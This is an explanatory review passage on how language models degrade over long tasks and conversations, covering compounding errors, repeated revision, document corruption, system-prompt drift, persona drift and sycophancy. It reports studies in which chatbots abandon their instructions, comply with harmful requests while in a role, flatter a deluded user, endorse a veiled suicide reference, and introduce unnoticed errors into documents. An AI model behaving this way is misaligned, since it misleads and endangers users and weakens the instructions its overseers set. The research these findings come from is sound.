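$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, that number doubles to about 138, though a gain of half a percentage point would barely show in a single-turn test. The same gain does very little for a weaker model, since going from 90% to 90.5% only raises the number of steps from 6.6 to 6.9. When accuracy is high, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

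Scores on short tests may seem to be levelling off while the length of the tasks that models can finish is still growing quickly, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

By the formula, Qwen3-32B's 50% chance of success at 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. That is lower than its nearly perfect first turn, which suggests that the model also gets worse as it goes along, and the turn-by-turn scores confirm this.

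### Which turn deserves the extra effort

The benefit of improving a particular turn depends on what happens to errors afterwards. In a ten-turn conversation with a 5% chance of a mistake at each turn, a developer could either make one turn error-free or add one perfect check after the fifth turn that corrects any mistakes the model would otherwise carry forward. The table gives the average number of correct replies out of ten.

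| | No extra care | Error-free first turn | Error-free last turn | Check after the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each error spoils all later replies | 7.62 | 8.03 | 7.66 | 8.60 |
| Turns are unrelated | 9.50 | 9.55 | 9.55 | 9.50 |

In a ten-turn conversation, a model might have a 95% chance of avoiding a mistake on each turn. If errors persist, reply $t$ is correct only when the model has made no mistake in the first $t$ turns, which has probability $0.95^t$. Making the first turn error-free then raises the expected number of correct replies about 13 times as much as making the last turn error-free, because it improves all ten replies instead of one. If the turns are unrelated, making any one turn error-free gives the same gain.

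When errors persist, extra care in the early turns has this advantage only if people use the replies along the way. If only the final result matters, a mistake at turn nine does as much damage as one at turn one. The chance that all ten turns are correct is 60%, and guaranteeing that any one turn is correct raises it to 63%.

The check adds the most correct replies when errors can be repaired, but only if it is reliable. A check that catches half of the errors adds 0.49 correct replies, still a little more than an error-free first turn adds. If it also makes one in ten correct totals wrong, the gain falls to 0.15.

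Errors do persist in some realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis over many turns and uses a model to label the cause of each wrong turn. Failures to recall, update or inherit earlier work made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and up to 69% of other models' errors. In the largest group, the new work was correct but started from a wrong intermediate result.

Models are not good at repairing such errors on their own. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of its attempts on one test of multi-turn tool use and 96% on another, and had limited success recovering without help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest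 model only 16.7%, possibly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Checking is therefore most promising where something outside the model, such as software tests, can detect an error.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons why accuracy might fall over a conversation. A longer history might make the task harder regardless of what the history contains, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

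Both effects appeared. Even with a completely correct history, turn accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This decline was smaller in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct.

Planting wrong totals in the history lowered accuracy further, and the more there were, the worse even the three largest models did. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model added the new number correctly, so a wrong total in the history does not lower it directly, and the planted errors must have caused new ones. The researchers suggest that models continue whatever pattern they see, which helps or hurts depending on whether the examples in the history are good. Large models are better at picking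 up patterns of either kind.

Planting the errors gives much stronger evidence than observing that they cluster. Munnangi and Savage observed clusters of errors with patients' questions, but a run of hard questions could explain that pattern.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning ruins practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They admit that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a useless search simply because it can't generate a better one.

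Another approach is to ask whether the risk of failure rises as a real task goes on. METR, a research organisation, measures how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If so, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In February 2026, Ord changed position, arguing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls.

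*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If some tasks are risky and others safe, successes at longer lengths come mostly from the safe ones, so the average risk seems to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk of failure is constant over time, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the two short attempts should both succeed more often than the long one. METR's data showed no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. In the older of two datasets, they suggested a rising risk for five leading models. In the newer one, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising risk may also mean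 only that longer tasks are harder per minute, so this is weak support for self-conditioning.

### Counting errors and processing errors

A single score for each turn doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored several parts of each reply separately. Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, worked through a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead.

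Over 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong. The risk of a first error in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The same risk for detecting duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Late in the run, the model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it missed many from 150 or more steps back and increasingly marked new codes as duplicates. Accuracy can therefore decline at different rates on different parts of an easy task.

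The counter, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, while the error rate for processing the records hardly changed. Adding a list of the codes already seen had a similar effect on the counter, even though it reduced duplicate errors. An application that adds helpful material to each message may therefore improve one part of a task and break another.

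Serval also planted a counter value that was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition, those later turns would be correct because each adds 1 to the previous value. The original error persists without causing new ones, so the harm differs from self-conditioning.

Stating the right count before every message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. It also prevented every counter error in 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, where 15 of 20 runs had failed without it. A single reminder after the first error was much less effective. Of the 15 runs that received one, four then stayed correct to the end and five never recovered. The reminders came from a program that already knew the right count, so an application with such a program would have little need for the model to count.

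According to Serval, these results are consistent with those from the running total, where models failed much sooner, because adding 1 is far easier than looking up a number and adding it. The main results come from one small model, so they show that the two kinds of error can occur separately but don't establish how often this happens.

### Four ways to take more care

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies on the running total:

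| Method | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before each reply | Planted errors no longer lowered accuracy | Long reasoning at every turn |
| Rechecking the old total first | Early gains for Gemma 3, almost none for Qwen3 thinking models | Much longer replies, which filled Gemma 3's available context sooner |
| Majority vote over several replies | Slight gain | Set to match the cost of step-by-step reasoning |
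| Keeping only the latest turns | Longer runs without errors | Less text to process, but the model loses older information |

Thinking helped the most. With it, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every total in the history was wrong as when every total was right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect, and Gemma 3 models prompted this way still made more mistakes after seeing errors. The Qwen3 thinking models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which may have trained them to produce right answers instead of likely continuations. The software also removed their old reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

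Thinking also let models do more in one reply. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed when a message named more than about six words. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, so the figures mainly show the size of the effect. But long reasoning is itself a sequence of steps, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error in one step makes an error in the next more likely.

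Removing old reasoning can make a model fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly through 196 calls. When it could not see its earlier reasoning, it usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The result may differ from that of the running-total task because the running total appears in every reply, whereas MD5 also requires the model to remember which number goes where.

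On the better of two services, the model with its reasoning kept produced a fingerprint in 34 runs, and 21 of those fingerprints (62%) were right. That rate requires an accuracy of about 99.75% per call, since 99% would have made only 14% of the fingerprints right. Another 71 runs on that service, some of them abandoned tests, never produced a fingerprint, so 62% overstates how dependable the model was.

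**Self-checking** failed partly because it added another long calculation. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. Gemma 3 improved at first, then collapsed earlier than it did without the checks because its long replies used up the available context. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

**Voting** did little for the running total but works very well in other conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, made all of them correctly.

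For each move, the program started a new call containing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It then sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a lead of $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p$ = 0.99 and $k$ = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The even-odds length rises from 69 steps to about 670,000, but this takes at least three times as many calls. Cheap models made the extra calls affordable. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

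The formula assumes that samples make independent mistakes and that each is more often right than wrong. Meyerson and colleagues checked this in advance by testing 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, whose errors tended to be correlated. In the running-total experiment, the samples in each vote followed the same long history, which may have contained errors, so they may have made the same mistakes. Voting also can't fix a wrong total that every sample starts from. When Pai and Xian replaced their tools with a second copy of the model, a vote over three samples corrected most arithmetic slips, but most of the remaining failures came from numbers that the first copy had carried forward wrongly.

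**A shorter history** needs the fewest resources of the four remedies. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, much as removing old replies helped with some sharded tasks. This method suits the running-total task unusually well because the last total contains everything that matters from the earlier turns. Similarly, each call in Meyerson and colleagues' program needs only the current position of the disks. In other conversations, a shorter history can leave out information that still matters, such as a budget the user mentioned ten turns ago.

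### When thinking is not enough

DeepSeek-R1 could complete more than 100 steps of the running total in one reply, while DeepSeek-V3, its non-thinking counterpart, could not complete four. Yet neither R1 nor o3 did better than ordinary models in the sharded conversations of 2025.

In the running-total task, the model knows the procedure and has all the numbers, so more computation can find the right answer. At the start of a sharded conversation, the model lacks some of the information it needs. However long it thinks, it can't work out that the answer is five hours until the user mentions that Jay's snowballs melt. Until then, it would do better to ask a question or wait.

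This explains only part of the result, because by the last turn of a sharded conversation the model has every fact and could start again. The Qwen3 thinking models apparently did something like this with the running total, where the old replies were just numbers they could ignore. The old replies in a sharded conversation may be harder to ignore, because they are explanations and half-finished solutions that mix the user's facts with the model's guesses.

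## Asking the model to revise its work again and again

Users often ask a model to revise work it has already finished. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such requests make up about 10% of 159,134 messages in WildChat. Some name a fault, while others only ask for a better version. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5 to 94.7 over five turns when feedback listed what was missing, but reached only 31.3 when the model had to find the faults itself.

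### Twelve rounds of improvement

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models revise the same piece of work over 12 turns. They used 50 tasks of each of three types: proposing a scientific idea, writing data-analysis code and solving a very hard maths problem. After the first answer, each turn repeated one of five instructions. Three were vague ("improve it", "make it better" and "refine it"). The other two were specific to the task. They asked for more novelty or practicality in ideas, more speed or readability in code, and more detail on each step or a different method in maths.

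Software tests checked the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the maths answers with the correct ones and rated the ideas for originality and feasibility. The researchers also measured how much the text changed, whether or not it got better. They converted the reply at each turn $t$ into a list of numbers $V(t)$ that represents its meaning, then calculated

$$\text{drift}(t)=1-\cos\big(V(1),V(t)\big),\qquad \text{volatility}(t)=1-\cos\big(V(t-1),V(t)\big)$$

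Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as arrows, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Drift compares a reply with the first one, and volatility compares it with the previous one. Both are near 0 when the meaning has hardly changed.

Ideas changed most at the second turn and only slightly by the fifth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that would follow ocean currents and map them. Asked for more novelty, it suggested engineered plankton with built-in sensors, and then an ocean-wide mind made of quantum-entangled organisms. By that third turn, originality had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10 and feasibility had dropped from 5 to 1. Neither rating changed after that, although by the twelfth turn Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Asking for practicality worked better, and Claude's ideas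 scored close to full marks for feasibility by the eighth turn. Llama 3.1 8B mostly repeated itself. When it was asked for novelty, its last versions were over 16 times as long as its first, but only about 8% of their phrases were new.

Code was usually best at the first turn. Claude initially passed 90% of the tests in the runs that asked for speed, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell almost to zero by the fourth turn. When the requests were vague ("make it better" and "refine it"), Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

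The collapse in pass rates probably overstates what would happen in an ordinary chat. From the second turn on, the models received only their previous answer and the new instruction, not the original problem, so they couldn't check which variable names or outputs the tests required. The bloat is more likely to carry over, since a model can keep a program short without seeing the original problem. In one of Llama's runs, the code passed at both the first and twelfth turns, but its readability rating fell from 8 to 2.

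Maths was the exception, as most new correct answers came between the eighth and twelfth turns. Averaged over the five instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail on each step worked far better than the other instructions, bringing Claude to 76% and Llama to 82%. With "improve it", Llama ended at about 34%. Javaji and colleagues think that explaining more makes a model expand its reasoning until it finds the right path.

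I would be cautious about the 82%.

Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4, yet it finished ahead on very hard problems whose wording was no longer in its context. A model graded the answers, so grading errors may account for some of the gain.

A model asked to revise its work repeatedly can find the right answer in a later turn and then lose it. One problem depends on a network of the numbers from 1 to *n*, in which two numbers are linked if they add up to a square. The network becomes connected when *n* reaches 14, because 14 links 2 to the rest (2 + 14 = 16 and 14 + 11 = 25). When repeatedly asked to "improve it", Claude answered 15 in the first two turns, gave the correct answer of 14 in the next four, and went back to 15 for the last six.

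### Naming the fault

RefineBench keeps the problem in view and varies the feedback. It has 1,000 problems, including essay questions, law exams and maths, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1, the judge, finds that it satisfies every item. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
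|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

Over five turns without feedback, changes in the 34 models' scores ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Law was a partial exception, because Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there.

The models could make most of the corrections when told what to check. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the whole checklist, without marking the items it had failed, it reached 75.8. When they gave models only half of the items, the models fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest. In later turns, DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 70% less reasoning than it had for its first answer, and that reasoning mostly confirmed the existing solution.

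The scores with feedback are close to a best case. The feedback repeats the criteria that the judge then applies, and the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may reveal part of the solution. Few users could give such complete feedback.

### Checks from outside the conversation

An external check can help even if it doesn't explain the fault. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at problems with known answers. After each wrong attempt, the model in some runs learned only that its answer was wrong. In other runs, a second model that could see the solution also pointed out where the mistake was. On the 30 maths problems of AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick ended with about 47% correct without the explanation and 73% with it, a difference of eight problems.

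Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even with detailed feedback, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached if it had used all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that remained unsolved and found that the usual cause was the model failing to act on clear and accurate feedback.

Their scores could not fall, because a model stopped working on a problem once it had the right answer. This is a second benefit of an external check. Such a check would have ended Claude's work on the network problem at the third turn, before Claude changed its answer back.

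For code, the check is usually a set of software tests. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 mostly older or smaller models repair programs that had failed, and fitted the success of each further attempt $t$ to a curve:

$$E(t)=E_0e^{-\lambda t},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $E_0$ is the initial success rate, $\lambda$ is how fast success declines, and $t_{1/2}$ is the number of attempts after which it has halved. For Qwen2.5-Coder, $\lambda$ is 0.46, so success halves every 1.5 attempts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, $\lambda$ is 1.33, and success halves in about half an attempt. Most of the models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

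The decline doesn't prove that repeated debugging makes a model worse, because easy bugs get fixed first and later attempts face harder problems. Still, Adnan and Kuhn report that clearing the conversation at a well-chosen point and restarting from the original problem can restore some of the lost effectiveness, which fits the earlier results on restarting with a consolidated prompt.

Other studies found a similar early plateau, but training may delay it. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model made nearly all of its six-point gain on AIME 2025 in the first round of revision, and gains were weaker on open-ended tasks with no clear error to fix. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) reports that models trained specifically to refine answers kept improving over several turns and rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

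### Damage that stays in the document

Each edit also risks damaging parts of the document that the model was not asked to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first and restore the original document. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

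The test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. Ten such round trips make a run of 20 edits. The score after $k$ edits is

$$RS@k=\text{sim}(s,\hat s_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document and $\hat s_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips. A separate program for each kind of document measures the similarity. For recipes, it ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalises a change to 800 g.

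The table shows the average scores of six of the 19 models, as percentages. A large loss is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
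| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short test predicted the final result poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

In individual runs, documents often came through a round trip almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single later one, so the decline was less steady than the averages suggest. These large losses accounted for at least 80% of the damage in every model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

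Damage kept accumulating, but more slowly. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 after 20 edits, whereas it would have scored about 56 if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first. In a longer trial, its score fell below 60 only by the hundredth edit. The slowdown may come from mixing fragile documents, which lose much of their content early, with robust ones that lose little.

Every edit took place in a new session, where the model received only the current files and one instruction. The losses therefore built up because errors remained in the files, not because of the chat history. Losses were larger in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing related but unnecessary files from its input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

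All four models tested did worse when given tools for editing files and running code, with GPT 5.4 scoring 68.3. But Laban and colleagues used only a basic set of tools. Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), points out that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software, and that the test measures how much content survives, not whether users got what they wanted.

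The models preserved Python code far better, and 17 of the 19 did so almost perfectly. The results are also likely to date quickly, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months. However, agents that edit office files still check their work poorly. In *DocOps* (2026), their most common failure was accepting a result that looked right without verifying that it met the exact requirements.

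### Five edits to one chart

In *ChartEditBench* (Kapadnis, Baghel and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the code for a chart and makes five changes in turn, each to its own previous version. If the new code fails to produce a chart, the next turn starts from the last version that worked. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 2.46 at the first edit to 1.97 at the fifth, and the score of InternVL3-1B, a very small model, fell from 1.62 to 1.09.

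Kapadnis and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating errors, but the edits also get harder by design. The first edit changes colours or titles, while the fourth and fifth may convert the chart to another type. Haiku's scores fall almost as much when grouped by difficulty as they do across turns, from 2.45 on easy edits to 2.00 on hard ones, so difficulty alone could explain most of the decline.

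There is some sign that mistakes carry over from earlier turns. Scores for following each instruction stayed fairly level, while similarity to the intended chart fell by about 35%. An early mistake that remains in the chart lowers similarity at every later turn, even if the model follows the new instruction correctly. Giving the model a correct chart before each edit would show how much of the decline comes from its earlier mistakes.

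### When to revise, stop or start afresh

Another turn is most likely to help when the user or a test can identify a fault. The request should name that fault and, for a document, the parts that must stay the same. A vague request is reasonable for the first two or three versions of an idea, when variety is useful, but the user should then choose among the versions instead of assuming the last is best. For hard maths, asking for more detail on each step is worth trying, preferably with some way to check the answer.

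If nobody can name a fault, it is safer to stop revising. If a test keeps failing after two to four informed attempts, starting a new conversation with the original problem is more likely to work than another repair. That range comes mostly from older models working on maths and short programs, so it is a rough guide, and more turns are worthwhile if the model is still fixing new faults.

Starting a new conversation is not enough when the model has damaged a document, because the damaged file goes into the new conversation too. The user needs to return to the last good copy. To have one, they need to save a copy before each edit and compare the two versions afterwards. Large losses can occur in a single round trip, so checking only the final version may make it hard to tell which edit caused the damage.

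## Keeping instructions, character and safeguards in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with Bing Chat, its new search chatbot, to five turns after some long chats had gone badly wrong. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*, the chatbot called one user an "enemy" after a series of questions and told another that it was never wrong.

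Some faults are visible in a single reply. Others appear only when replies from different turns are compared, as when a chatbot refuses a request at first and grants it an hour later. Single-turn tests therefore can't measure consistency across turns. Researchers use the term *drift* for a model's gradual departure from its initial instructions, character or standards.

### Bing's five-turn limit

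Microsoft explained in its announcement *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After five turns, users had to clear the history and start a new topic, and they could have at most 50 turns a day. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The limit therefore made little difference to most people, but it removed good late turns along with bad ones. Microsoft published no error rates by turn, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the trouble came from conversation length. People who continue a conversation with a search chatbot for 50 messages may also be trying to provoke it.

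Microsoft raised the limit to six turns a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By 8 March the limit was ten turns per session and 120 a day, and Digital Trends quotes Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi crediting steady progress by the engineers.

### Instructions that fade

Applications usually steer a chatbot with a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the first user message. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long chatbots keep following their system prompts. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. For example, one might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy.

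To check the French speaker at the fifth turn, for example, the researchers took the conversation up to that point and replaced the newest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then estimated the probability that the reply was in French. The researchers did not add the test question or its answer to the conversation, so neither could act as a reminder.

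The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering things such as characters, answer formats and facts to remember. They then ran 200 conversations between two chatbots, each given a randomly chosen prompt. Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions less and less over the eight turns. It also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never seen. This might be because models tend to continue whatever pattern the history contains, and half of the history consisted of the other chatbot's messages.

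Li and colleagues suggest a cause in *attention*, the calculation that gives every earlier word or word fragment a weight as a model writes. The weights add up to 1. They measured the share that fell on the system prompt in a smaller Llama 2 model. In the example they plot, this share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If attention were spread evenly over a growing text, the share would fall smoothly within replies too.

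Their remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the system prompt's share directly. If the share is $\pi$, the method replaces it with

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

and shrinks all the other weights so that the total is still 1. With $k$ = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and everything else falls from 96% to 80%. The model followed its instructions better, but its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell as the intervention got stronger.

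Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped. It worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation but worse early on, and it used up much of the model's context window. But any developer can do it without access to the model's internals.

The success of split-softmax shows that attention to the system prompt affects how well a model follows it. It doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift, because extra attention might help regardless of the cause. Li and colleagues say only that fading attention and drift occur together. Their models date from 2023, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to current chatbots.

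### Drift that levels off

If drift simply accumulated, every turn would take a model further from its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no such trend over eight to ten turns. They compared the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays true to the original goal. The measure of the difference at turn $t$ is

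$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

where $q_t$ is the tested model's probability for each continuation $y$ and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. $D_t$ is 0 if the two models agree exactly.

In one experiment, three open models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated shop and airline services. Their average divergence from GPT-4.1 was between 5.8 and 6.9 and varied little from the early turns to the late ones. In the other experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points of 100 to 200 words in total, while the user pushed for a chattier style at every turn. Divergence rose and fell but did not keep growing.

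Dongre and colleagues explain this as a balance between forces that push a model away from its goal and forces that pull it back. They fitted the change from one turn to the next to a straight line:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t,\qquad D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

$D^*$ is the level at which divergence stops changing on average. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so $D^*$ was 20.4. The researchers read the negative $b$ as evidence of a restoring force.

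This reading goes beyond the evidence. If divergence were pure noise around a fixed average, with nothing pulling it back, $b$ would be close to −1, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was −1.05. With reminders, the 8B model's $b$ was −2.44. Under the formula, each departure from the level would then lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would grow instead of settling. Eight turns are too few to establish a process of this kind. The simpler finding that divergence did not climb is more secure.

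Quality can also be poor even when the trend is level. In the customer experiment, a model judge gave the three models only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 on average for staying true to their role and goal. Restating the goal at turns four and seven raised these scores to 3.3–3.4 and lowered divergence by 6 to 12%. Reminders were less dependable in the rewriting task, where the estimated divergence level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with them, from 14.8 to 15.7.

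The disagreement with Li and colleagues is smaller than it seems. They measured whether a model obeyed a rule, while Dongre and colleagues measured how much it differed from another model reading the same conversation. The second measure would not change if both models got worse in the same way. Quality can also fall early and then level off, as it did with patients' follow-up questions. Neither experiment went beyond ten turns, so they don't show whether a chatbot is stable after a hundred.

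### How the topic changes a model's character

Developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but this character can drift even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, tracked it inside three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The average difference between its activations as itself and in a role gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

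Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed within their usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with each of the three models that played the user.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, not on where the model was before. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept models in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models describe their inner experience moved them out of it.

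Much of this drift may therefore be the model's response to conversations becoming more personal or philosophical. The drift can also reverse. In one test, the first message told Qwen 3 32B to play a dealer in inside information, and the model began answering unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

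A model is more likely, but not certain, to do harm when it is away from its usual character. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model complied more often when the opening turn was further from the assistant's end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

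To hold a model in place, the researchers used *activation capping*:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 10, the formula shifts activations at position 6 by 4 units in the assistant's direction and leaves activations at position 12 unchanged. On prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

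The evidence that capping helps in long conversations is weaker. It comes from a few selected cases, replayed with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it expressed doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a user's veiled reference to suicide, while the capped model recognised the distress. These cases show that capping can help, but not how often it does. The three models are also mid-sized and wrote no reasoning before replying, so the results may not apply to the main commercial chatbots.

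### Standing firm for 25 turns

A model should also keep to a correct answer when the user merely insists on a wrong one. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it over much longer conversations than most earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of something false and gave a new one-sentence argument for it every turn, for up to 25 turns.

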